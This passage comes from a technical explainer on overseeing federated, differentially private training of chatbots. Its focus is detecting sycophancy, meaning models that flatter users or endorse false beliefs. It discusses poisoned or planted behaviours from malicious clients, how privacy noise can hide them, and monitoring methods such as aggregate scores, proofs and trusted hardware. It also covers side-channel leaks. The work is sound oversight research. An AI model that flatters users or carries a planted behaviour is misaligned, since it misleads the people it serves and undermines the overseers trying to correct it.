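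Clipping works best against unusually long updates. A sycophantic client's update is about as long as anyone else's, with 1% of its length along v, so clipping shortens it about as much as the others.

### How many clients can a guarantee cover?

Experiments show only that a defence stopped the attacks somebody tried. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, prove guarantees that hold whatever the bad clients send. Since client-level differential privacy limits how much one client can change the distribution of trained models, it also limits how much a small group can change a classifier's average prediction. Ignoring δ, the most likely answer stays the same if the number of bad clients is below

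K = ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that privately trained models give to their first and second choices. With p₁ = 0.99, p₂ = 0.01 and ε = 0.63, K is about 3.6, so the guarantee covers three clients.

A lower ε raises K if the probabilities stay the same. But it requires more noise, which makes the model less confident and brings p₁ and p₂ closer together. Xie and colleagues therefore found that an intermediate ε covered the most clients:

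| Two-way task | Clients | ε | Bad clients covered | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | 200 | 0.63 | about 4 | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Photograph of an aeroplane or a bird | 200 | 0.15 | 4, at 80% confidence | 81.9% | 64.4% |

On a third task, judging whether posts from 805 Twitter accounts were positive or negative, the best ε was about 0.22. Accuracy at almost the same ε was 55%, compared with 64% without privacy.

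Even these small numbers are favourable. They are the highest any test example reached, so most examples had weaker protection, and training lasted only one to three rounds. The guarantee applies to an average over many separately trained models (up to 1,000 in these experiments), and training each additional one uses more of the privacy budget.

The running example has much weaker privacy, with ε ≈ 4.4 for a phone that takes part once. The formula would cover a single bad client only if the classifier gave its first choice about 6,600 times the probability of its second.

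Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how far bad clients can shift any bounded score, which covers chatbots that write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list. The score could be the rate at which a model corrects a false belief. For Gaussian noise, the privacy definition by Dong and colleagues gives a tighter limit. If the model would correct the belief 80% of the time without bad clients, one worst-case client in a round of the running example could not push the rate below 44%. That lower bound falls to 12% with two such clients in the same round and 1.5% with three, and the guarantee is practically useless beyond that.

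### Later results on language models

Later work on language models gives little reason to expect more from noise. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), federated training of a medical question-answering model stayed stable only with a noise multiplier of 0.0001 or less, and at that level the answers got worse while a planted behaviour persisted. By the zCDP formula, a multiplier of 0.0001 gives one client's update an ε of about 50 million, which is effectively no privacy. Mehmood and colleagues trained a language model with 1,000 clients at ε between 2 and 8, so the instability isn't universal, but they measured accuracy, not resistance to unwanted behaviour.

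*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) instead examines the clients' LoRA updates to filter out malicious ones. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, 30% of clients were malicious, a far larger share than the guarantees cover, and its best version scored 52.7% higher than a rival filter on one safety measure. However, the method needs the individual updates that secure aggregation hides.

Noise can also give cover to someone who deliberately wants to change the model's behaviour.

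### When most clients share the preference

A guarantee against a few bad clients limits how far they can move the trained model from the one the remaining clients would have produced without them. If 900 of 1,000 clients reward agreement, the remaining clients' model is already sycophantic. The guarantee then limits how much the few clients who would have corrected its flattering answers can change them.

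The experiments with planted behaviours have a similar limitation. In the tests by Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, so their updates could undo some of the damage. The attack also became less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. When clients share a liking for flattery, there is no honest majority whose updates would counteract it.

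The problem can also arise without anyone acting badly. *FedDetox* (2026) warns that ordinary clients' private data, such as angry emails, can undo a model's earlier safety training during federated preference training. Filtering out unusual clients would not help if most clients have such data. Where clients do differ, a filter may remove people whose values are merely uncommon. According to *Vision Paper* (2026), distinguishing deliberate poisoning from legitimate differences in preference is an unsolved problem.

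### What private training does to behaviour

Noise interferes more with learning rare patterns in clients' data than common ones. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) found that private fine-tuning made language models more biased, mainly in tests of gender stereotypes. It attributes this to noise interfering more with learning from examples that contradicted the stereotypes, because the training data contained fewer of them. If most conversations reward agreement and only a few reward correction, the same mechanism could make a model more sycophantic than training without noise would.

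Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how noise affects how well a model learns facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles on topics that included AI products released after its original training. They had it write articles on those topics and checked the claims. Without the noise, 37.7% of the claims were correct. The share fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and to 31.6% at ε = 8, which is slightly below the 32.9% the model scored before fine-tuning. The noise did not noticeably damage what the model already knew.

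In a second experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise for ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. These privacy guarantees cover single training examples, and protecting whole clients would generally take more noise. A habit that most clients reward could easily appear more than 900 times in a round, so a model may still learn the habit but not the specific facts it needs to correct someone.

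This also makes sycophancy harder to measure. A model that hasn't learned a fact may endorse a user's false belief out of ignorance, and a test that counts endorsements would record that as sycophancy. The overseer can tell the two apart by asking the same question without the user's opinion.

Noise does not always make behaviour worse. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model pre-trained with differential privacy at ε = 2, with two similar models trained without it. VaultGemma favoured stereotyped sentences less, as measured by the probabilities each model gave to different sentences, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to the text it wrote or its answers to questions. The study tested only one private model, so differences in training other than the noise could explain some of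 these results.

The most direct evidence on safety in federated adapters comes from Sarwar and Dipta, whose results show that noise has little effect in either direction. They claim in their abstract that private training raised the share of safe outputs by up to three points, but in their main results, 15 of 18 comparisons between training with and without noise differ by at most one point. The three larger differences were all in the smallest model and went in both directions. The federation had only three clients, and the published algorithm adds noise without first clipping the updates, so the stated values of ε have no clear basis.

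None of these experiments measured sycophancy, and no published study appears to have measured how differentially private training changes it. *Vision Paper* predicts that noise may harm preference training more than it harms ordinary fine-tuning. Based on the arithmetic, noise would probably swamp a preference that few clients share and leave a widespread one largely intact. An experiment could test this by separately varying the noise multiplier and the share of clients who reward agreement, then measuring how often each resulting model endorses false beliefs.

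## How could an overseer learn more without seeing individual updates?

Model updates are poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because clients send them for another purpose. An overseer who can change the protocol can ask clients to report on the behaviour instead. Oh and Bui call for auditing methods that assess alignment from aggregate signals alone. In the simplest such method, each client sends one extra number.

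### Asking the clients directly

Each client computes a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 might mean that most of the feedback the client trained on rewarded agreement with false claims. The client attaches the score to its update as one extra entry, so secure aggregation hides it too, and the server learns only the sum of the scores plus Gaussian noise.

Suppose that the hundred carriers in a round of the running example each score 1, everyone else scores 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The detection index is then 100/5 = 20, compared with 1 for the same carriers in the full update. The index is higher for the scores because the noise must be large enough to hide the most that any client could contribute, and a carrier contributes that maximum when it reports a score of 1 but only 1% of it when it pushes along v. At a 1% false-positive rate, the overseer needs 361 carriers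 for a 90% chance of detection from the updates, but only 18 from the scores.

The extra privacy cost is small. Adding or removing one client changes the total score by at most 1, so the query has μ = 1/5 = 0.2 under the Gaussian definition of privacy. Training with z = 1 has μ = 1. Together they have

μ = √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02,

which is what training alone would have with a noise multiplier of 1/1.02 ≈ 0.98. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε rises from about 4.4 to 4.5. The operator could cancel the increase by raising z to 1.02. The effective multiplier stays at 0.98 if the overseer repeats the query in every round, because both costs grow at the same rate. Asking many questions is more expensive. With 25 separate scores per client, the queries cost as much as the training, and the effective multiplier falls to 0.71.

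The score can also come from the updates themselves. If the overseer sends v to the clients, each one can compute its update's component along v and cap it at ±0.02 × C. For the same privacy loss, the noise in the total is then 0.1 × C. A hundred carriers shift the total by 1 × C, so the index is 10. But ordinary variation between clients now matters more than the noise. If each client's component varies by 0.01 × C, the index falls to about 3.

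### What the query assumes

An index of 20 is reliable only if clients report honestly. Secure aggregation hides a client that sends 1,000 instead of 1, and a client that deliberately trains the model to flatter users can report 0. Sycophancy learned from users' approval usually involves no attacker, so software faults are probably the bigger worry. The overseer can catch some of these faults by having a known number of its own test devices report 1, much as auditors use canaries to check their detection power.

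The score also has to separate carriers from other clients. Suppose only 70% of carriers score 1, and 5% of other clients do too. A round without carriers would total about 50, and a hundred carriers would raise that to about 115. The total also varies by chance, by about 7, which brings the combined noise to 8.5 and the index to 65/8.5 ≈ 7.6. If the overseer's estimate of the 5% is uncertain by two percentage points, the index drops to 3. A harmless change in what users talk about could shift that 5% by as much, so the overseer needs to validate the score on public conversations first.

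Even an accurate score describes what clients reward. It doesn't show how the trained model will behave.

### Testing the model on the clients' own prompts

Federated evaluation tests the model's behaviour on the clients. The server sends out two models, such as the new one and its predecessor. Each client runs both on prompts from its own conversations, judges the answers locally, and reports 1 if only the new model was sycophantic, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 otherwise. The server receives the noisy total.

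Suppose 10,000 clients each test one prompt, and sycophancy rises from 20% to 22% because 6% of prompts get worse and 4% get better. The expected total is 200, which is 600 prompts that got worse minus 400 that got better. Chance variation between prompts has a standard deviation of 31.6, and adding privacy noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises the combined figure only to 32.0. The index is therefore about 6.3, and the privacy noise barely reduces the overseer's ability to detect the change in this example.

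That result depends on adding the noise once, to the total. If each of the 10,000 clients instead added noise of 5 to its own report, the total noise would be 500, which would hide the rise of 200.

Clients can also report results by topic. If each client counts towards only one topic, removing a client changes only one total by at most 1, so the privacy loss is no greater for fifty topics than for one. This helps detect narrow changes that central prompts miss. If 1% of clients have a conversation about stopping medication, and sycophancy in those conversations rises from 20% to 60%, the total for that topic is about 40, eight times the noise. Finding the same change with general prompts on the server took about 158,000 prompts per model.

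A test run on the client can include the client's personal adapter, which a central test cannot. A device that can train an adapter can also run the model, but it may not be able to judge the answers well. Recognising sycophancy requires knowing whether the user was right, and a judge model small enough for a phone may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

### A deployed system that labels private text

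If the local judge is weak, an overseer can run a better one on protected server hardware. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does this to learn what people use the company's Recorder app for.

As in Google's newer training system for Gboard, phones upload encrypted data that only approved programs can read. A policy attached to each upload names these programs, and a key service, also running in protected hardware, gives the decryption keys only to them. Gemma 3 4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, then labels each upload separately. The program resets the model's state after every upload so that nothing carries over to the next. It limits each upload's contribution, adds up the labels, and releases the totals only after adding noise. Google's analysts can see how common each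 topic is but cannot read a transcript.

The policy fixes ε, δ and the number of times each upload may be used, but the operator supplies the labelling prompt when the program runs. The noise would protect a phone even from a prompt written to single it out. An overseer could therefore replace "What is this transcript about?" with "Did the assistant endorse a false claim?" and keep the same privacy guarantee. The Recorder deployment measures topics, and there is no report of anyone using the system to measure sycophancy.

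The ε guarantee covers one upload, so a person who uploads ten conversations has weaker protection. Cheu and colleagues plan to let operators define the protected unit as, for example, one user's data for a week.

According to slides published by USENIX, the computing conference association, Google's production jobs run only on ordinary processors and handle up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. Models above 20 billion parameters are difficult to run because of speed and memory limits. A hundred thousand labelled conversations would be ample for the comparison of 20% with 22%, which needs about 6,500 answers per model. The quality of a four-billion-parameter judge is a more serious limit than batch size.

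A newer Google design keeps the content on the phone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a protocol in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. The server can add the messages but can decrypt only the total, with help from small committees of phones. Google plans to use the protocol to measure how often Android's on-device safety classifiers are right when they flag something. A chatbot's overseer wants something close to this measurement, but the protocol only adds numbers, so each phone has to evaluate its own content.

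### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

None of these methods stops a client from lying. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware as techniques for verifying what a hidden party did.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A client first sends a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that fixes its update without showing it. It then proves a statement about the contents. For an update of (0.6, −0.3) and a clipping norm of 1, the statement would be

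0.6² + (−0.3)² = 0.45 ≤ 1,

but the server learns only that the sum of squares is at most 1. The client must use the same committed numbers in secure aggregation. Clipping then no longer depends on the honesty of the client's software. A similar proof can show that a behaviour score lies between 0 and 1, which would block the client that reports 1,000.

The overhead depends mainly on the number of parameters. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) adds such proofs to secure aggregation with about 10% more communication. A client needs just under 80 seconds of computation for 250,000 16-bit parameters. If the time grows in proportion, the running example's 10 million parameters would take nearly an hour per client per round. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server enforce any public rule and drop the updates that break it. Clients help check one another's updates,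 and training a handwritten-digit classifier with 100 clients took 2.4 seconds per round. Neither result shows that the method is practical for a language model's adapter on a phone.

A short update can still be harmful. An update of length 1 that points entirely along v passes the length check, and so do the carriers' updates.

The server could instead require each client to prove that its update's component along v is at most 0.02 × C. Clients can prove this because the component is a simple weighted sum, but the rule would be poor at filtering out a mild habit. If clients' components vary by 0.01 × C around their averages, it would reject about 16 of the hundred carriers and about 20 of the 900 other clients. It would work much better against a single client pushing by C along v, if the overseer knew v.

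Proofs also don't show where data came from. A client can prove that it calculated a score correctly from certain conversations even if it invented them.

### Inspecting updates inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can run the same computations that a server could run on readable updates, and release only the result. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues proposed the design behind Google's current systems in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), partly because secure aggregation scales poorly and can fail when an attacker controls many fake clients. The processor signs a fingerprint of the code running in its protected area. This signature, called an attestation, lets a phone or a key service refuse to share data with any other program.

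An inspection for sycophancy could work as follows:

1. Clients encrypt their updates for one published program.
2. The program decrypts the updates inside the hardware and measures each one's component along v.
3. It counts how many exceed a threshold and adds noise to the count.
4. If the noisy count is low enough, it adds noise to the summed update and releases it. Otherwise it releases only a rejection.

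This recovers some of the information about k that secure aggregation hides. Thirty clients that each push by 0.1 × C produce the same total, 3 × C, as 300 that each push by 0.01 × C. With a threshold of 0.05 × C, the program would count about thirty clients in the first case and almost none in the second. Noise of 5 would leave that difference clear but still hide a single unusual client, as differential privacy requires.

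The verdict needs noise because it also reveals information about clients. If an overseer runs the noise-free model on test prompts inside the hardware and releases only a pass or fail, adding a little noise to the test score would not guarantee privacy, because one client's update could in principle change the model's answer to every prompt. Testing the model after adding the training noise avoids this problem and causes no further privacy loss.

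Daly and colleagues have built most of what this would require. Their programs receive the training data instead of updates, and can run evaluations as well as training. A program that has the conversations could compute behaviour scores itself, so the overseer would not have to trust each phone's calculation. Daly and colleagues hope to combine their training programs with the labelling system that Cheu and colleagues describe, but they have not reported a behavioural check that decides whether a model may leave the hardware.

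Their system also reaches a broader group of users. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model the old way, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days, and phones that were often available were overrepresented. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them equally. Measurements of behaviour in that group would be less distorted by who charges their phone at night.

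The overseer loses some freedom in return. The programs that may process a phone's data must be specified before the phone uploads it, so an overseer who thinks of a new program later has to collect new data. A program can accept new prompts or settings while it runs only if it was written to do so. The decryption keys also expire. With a 30-day limit, an overseer who hears about a problem two months after training could not decrypt the data.

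The overseer also cannot repeat a measurement to average out the noise. If a training program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it may resume from a state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Resuming from an earlier state could release a second noisy version of the same result, and averaging four such versions would halve the noise.

### Who has to be trusted

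Someone who controls the server might try to copy a program's saved state and run the same round twice. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) explains how this exposes a client when the noise is correlated between rounds. The attacker includes the target in one copy of the round and fills the rest of both copies with fake clients that send zeros. If both copies use the same noise and the total for one parameter is 7.3 with the target and 7.0 without, the target sent 0.3. FedAttr's subset sums allow the same kind of subtraction.

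Takagi and Hasegawa's defence is to have randomly chosen clients check the state before the hardware finishes each round. The attacker would need its own clients to be chosen as auditors. In a simplified case where a tenth of all clients are corrupt and every auditor must approve, eight auditors would reduce the attacker's chance to one in 100 million, the example failure rate in their paper. They prove the privacy guarantee assuming that the hardware works, a trusted service certifies the list of clients, and the share of corrupt clients is limited. The audits check only whether the server followed the protocol, so they wouldn't detect a sycophantic model.

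Google's systems deal with copying through the key service, which keeps a protected record of what each program has already released. Cheu and colleagues assume that the hardware's manufacturer does not collude with the operator. The hardware can also leak information through side channels, such as the timing of messages or the amount of memory in use. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an insider controls every upload except one. An encrypted table of app and phone types was 190 bytes long if the remaining person used Reddit on Android, and 217 bytes if they used it on iOS, because the iOS entry added a row. A table of behaviours by topic could leak in the same way.

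Bell-Clark and colleagues now add random padding to the messages and propose a similar defence for memory use. They list four other channels, including timing and patterns of memory access, as open research. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new channels, so their design encrypts individual values even inside the hardware. That encryption would prevent the inspection described above, because the program could no longer read individual updates.

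### Comparing the options

| Option | What it reveals | Who must be trusted | Privacy cost | Language-model scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct query | A noisy total of scores | Clients, to score honestly | z falls from 1 to about 0.98 for one score | Yes, if clients can compute the score |
| Federated evaluation on devices | Noisy totals by model and topic | Clients and their local judges | About the same as a direct query | Limited by what the devices can run |
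| Validity proofs | Whether each update obeys a stated rule | Nobody, for the rule itself | None, apart from showing which clients failed | Not shown for adapters of 10 million parameters |
| Trusted hardware | Whatever the published program releases | The hardware's maker, and people who check the program | Set by the program | Labelling with a 4-billion-parameter model; training up to 10 million parameters |

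The direct query is the first choice for a behaviour that the overseer can already define, because it adds little overhead and works with existing secure aggregation. Federated evaluation is more informative because it tests the model on real prompts. Proofs are worth adding where clients might cheat, mainly to enforce the limits on scores and updates.

Trusted hardware would let an overseer learn the most, but training a large chatbot in it is still some way off. Daly and colleagues say that much larger models may need graphics processors and faster communication between machines. None of the options would find a behaviour that nobody has thought to describe. A labelling model with a broad prompt, such as an instruction to flag anything unusual in the assistant's answers, would come closest.

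### A draft standard for agent systems

This conflict between privacy and inspection has begun to appear in proposed standards. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) covers companies that jointly train models for AI agents without sharing their records. Kale, who works at Cisco, submitted the latest version in July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, so nobody is obliged to follow it.

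The draft states that no single mechanism can fully keep updates private and also allow them to be inspected. It offers three approaches: hide the updates and test only the aggregate and the released model, let a trusted component read the updates, or use limited checks such as length proofs and trusted hardware. Operators must record their choice in the task's configuration, which participants can inspect before they contribute. Kale leaves open whether existing proof systems can handle updates as large as LoRA adapters.

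The draft recommends testing released models for memorised data and sensitive outputs, and blocking a release if the risk of disclosure is unacceptable. It also recommends evaluating models before release as a defence against poisoned updates, and says robust aggregation can't replace this evaluation. The record of each release should include a summary of the evaluation, available to participants and auditors under access controls.

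The draft does not specify what the summary should contain. The draft mentions attempts to alter safety behaviour, but its example configuration requires only a "security evaluation", which a model that flatters users could pass. An operator could follow all the draft's recommendations and still repeat OpenAI's mistake of releasing a model without testing it for sycophancy.

The draft also advises against publishing results for every round when groups are small, because subtracting one round's total from another's could expose a single company. Kale asks whether the standard should prohibit per-round results below a certain group size. Noise would protect each company but also hide much of what the overseer wants to know. With noise of 5, ten carriers among 25 companies have an index of 2, so the overseer would have to combine about four rounds to detect them reliably.
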